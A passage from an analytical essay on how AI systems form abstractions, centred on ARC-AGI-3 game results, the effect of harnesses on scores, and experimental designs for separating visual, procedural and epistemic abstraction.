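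People did better on the patterns with rules, but the networks usually did better on the matched patterns, which suggests that they had learned which tiles tend to go together rather than the rule that explains why. These were small networks trained by trial and reward, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The control is still useful, and in the grid puzzle it would be a set of grids where the shape that turns green has the same typical size, colour and position as before, but isn't always the largest. A solver that finds both sets equally easy is probably not using the rule.

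### Games without instructions

A game can keep supplying contrary evidence, whereas a static puzzle can include only a little. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark, has 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, launched this version in March 2026.

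Two leading models of that spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 per cent and 0.18 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their runs. In one game, Opus identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out how to combine them to paint the target. In another, it won the first level in 37 actions, although it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing. Opus built on its earlier mistake, concluding that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

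Opus had read the layout and carried out a winning sequence, so its main failure was not revising a false claim. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but could not settle on it, comparing one game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong in turn. These two failures may call for different tests.

Part of the explanation, however, lay outside the models. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and stores its records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, a method called compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A model may therefore fail to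 revise a theory in response to new evidence because it no longer has a record of the theory.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, raised the scores dramatically. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, but at different reasoning settings. When the settings match, the gap is about as large at maximum effort and wider at every lower setting:

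| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of static puzzles, and at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score was obtained with the provider adapter, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, so the ranking of the models depends on the software around them.

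ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware. In the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent, while the previous year's winner had scored 24.03 per cent. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent.

These results show that at least some AI systems can work out unfamiliar rules. Later levels often add to a game or expose a mistaken theory, so a nearly perfect score is strong evidence that Astra and its harness can find objects, carry out plans and correct claims, at least in closed, deterministic games. But the score combines all three abilities, so it can't show whether they are separate.

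A benchmark score also doesn't show that a neural network formed the abstractions behind it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, with the help of pattern-matchers. Its designers wrote those pattern-matchers, so they supplied much of its visual abstraction.

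### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes look like algebra. In one game it recorded "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which gives the level, the position of a rotating hub and the length of a mechanism. It wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". It also listed controls with their coordinates, as in "rotate=(49,18)". ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

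All three kinds of abstraction appear in these lines. The record of the hub and the lengths reduces a picture of 4,096 cells to a few quantities. The plan is a sequence of operations on those quantities. "Rotate=(49,18)" is a claim about what a control does, and pressing the control could prove it wrong.

The notes don't show how Astra chose its moves. The adapter preserved reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see, and the large gap between the two harnesses suggests the visible notes left out much of what the model needed. Some notes may also be accurate records that Astra never used.

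A simple test would be to swap the coordinates of two controls in Astra's notes and watch which one Astra presses. If it presses the wrong one, it was using the notes. If it then sees the unexpected result and corrects the entry, it has also revised a claim based on evidence. This is an interchange intervention on text, so it requires no access to the network's activations.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studied rule learning in infants, has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI system explicitly builds and manipulates such models. He adds that the key question is how robust this ability is, that nobody yet knows the answer, and that OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works.

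He is right that the notes are symbolic and that Astra seems to play well partly by writing them. Whether this supports his wider view depends on how Astra produces them. A network could write the same algebraic notes using many overlapping heuristics, the way Llama3-8B does arithmetic, or using variables of its own.

### Do the notes belong to the network?

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go. They argued that if Otto always carries the notebook and trusts it, the address is one of his beliefs, just as if he remembered it. On their view, a rule in Astra's notes could be one of Astra's beliefs.

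For a network, the answer depends on what "the network" means. If it means the weights, the rule of a particular game never belongs to it, because the weights don't change during play and the rule is lost if the record of the game is deleted. If it means the network while it is running, the notes are part of its input, and the activations they produce could meet the four conditions for a genuine abstraction. On either reading, the ability to invent a compact notation for an unfamiliar game is in the weights, since Astra devised the notation itself.

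The question matters more when the harness tells the model what sort of notes to keep. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test their ideas about a game with short runs of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. The model supplies the hypotheses, but the harness makes it keep track of which ones have failed.

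The Schema harness, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, divides the work into state grounding, which turns the grid into objects and variables, and mechanism discovery, which finds how an action changes them. These resemble visual and epistemic abstraction respectively. The harness has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games this way, compared with 13.33 per cent under the official harness. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the rise but surely not most of it.

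Sol's weights were the same in both cases, so it could already read the grids and write the programs well enough. The harness seems to have supplied the routine of testing claims against evidence. So it was something like a repair for missing epistemic abstraction, but it also kept a record of past moves, which helps Sol's memory. Comparing it with a harness that kept the same record but never prompted Sol to test its claims would separate the effect of testing from the effect of memory.

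Swapping notes between models could help show what the text contributes. If a weaker model plays well with Astra's notes, most of the abstraction is in the notes. If only Astra can use them, much of it depends on how Astra reads them.

### Shared parts, combined tasks and spoken answers

Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has separate parts. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut damaged a network that had learned to connect written words with their meanings. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, and severe damage to another mainly impaired its performance on concrete words. But the network had no part devoted to either kind of word, since both sets of connections contributed to both kinds, to different degrees.

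Shared components can also hide differences between the three kinds of abstraction. An attention head that tracks which value belongs to which name might be used for a shape's size, a variable in a procedure and a term in a claim. Disabling it would damage all three kinds, even if the network did everything else separately for each. Swapping in a specific value is therefore a better test than removing a component, because it leaves the shared components working.

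Tasks that need all three kinds cause a different problem. Suppose a solver reads a grid correctly with probability v, finds the right rule with probability e and applies it correctly with probability p. If these are independent, it solves the puzzle with probability

v × e × p.

A score of 73 per cent could mean that each probability is about 0.9, or that two are perfect and the third is 0.73. To separate them, an experimenter can supply the missing steps:

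| What the solver receives | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A list of shapes, and the rule | p | 0.95 |
| A list of shapes, without the rule | e × p | 0.76 |
| The grid, and the rule | v × p | 0.57 |

In this example, e is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8 and v is 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6, so the solver should get 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 46 per cent, of complete puzzles right. A much lower score would mean that the steps interfere with one another, which is quite likely here because a solver that misreads the example pairs will also find it harder to infer the rule.

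Verbal reports are the hardest confound to remove, because asking about a claim is a natural way to test for it. Claude described its own method of addition incorrectly. Large models that could state Newton's law still failed to use it on unlabelled orbits. In Beger's study, the stated rules usually matched the models' grids, but a rule can match a grid without having produced it. Asking for an explanation may also change how a model plays. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed it in a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

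A model's choices in a game can show whether it treats a theory as a claim, even if it never states the theory. Suppose a model has won a level with the false theory that clicking teleports its character. Before the next level, the experimenter could offer it a choice of two free moves, one that would give the same result whether or not the theory was true and one that would expose the mistake. A model that treats the theory as a claim it might have to give up should choose the move that tests the theory more often when it has reason to doubt it, and should change its plan after seeing the result.
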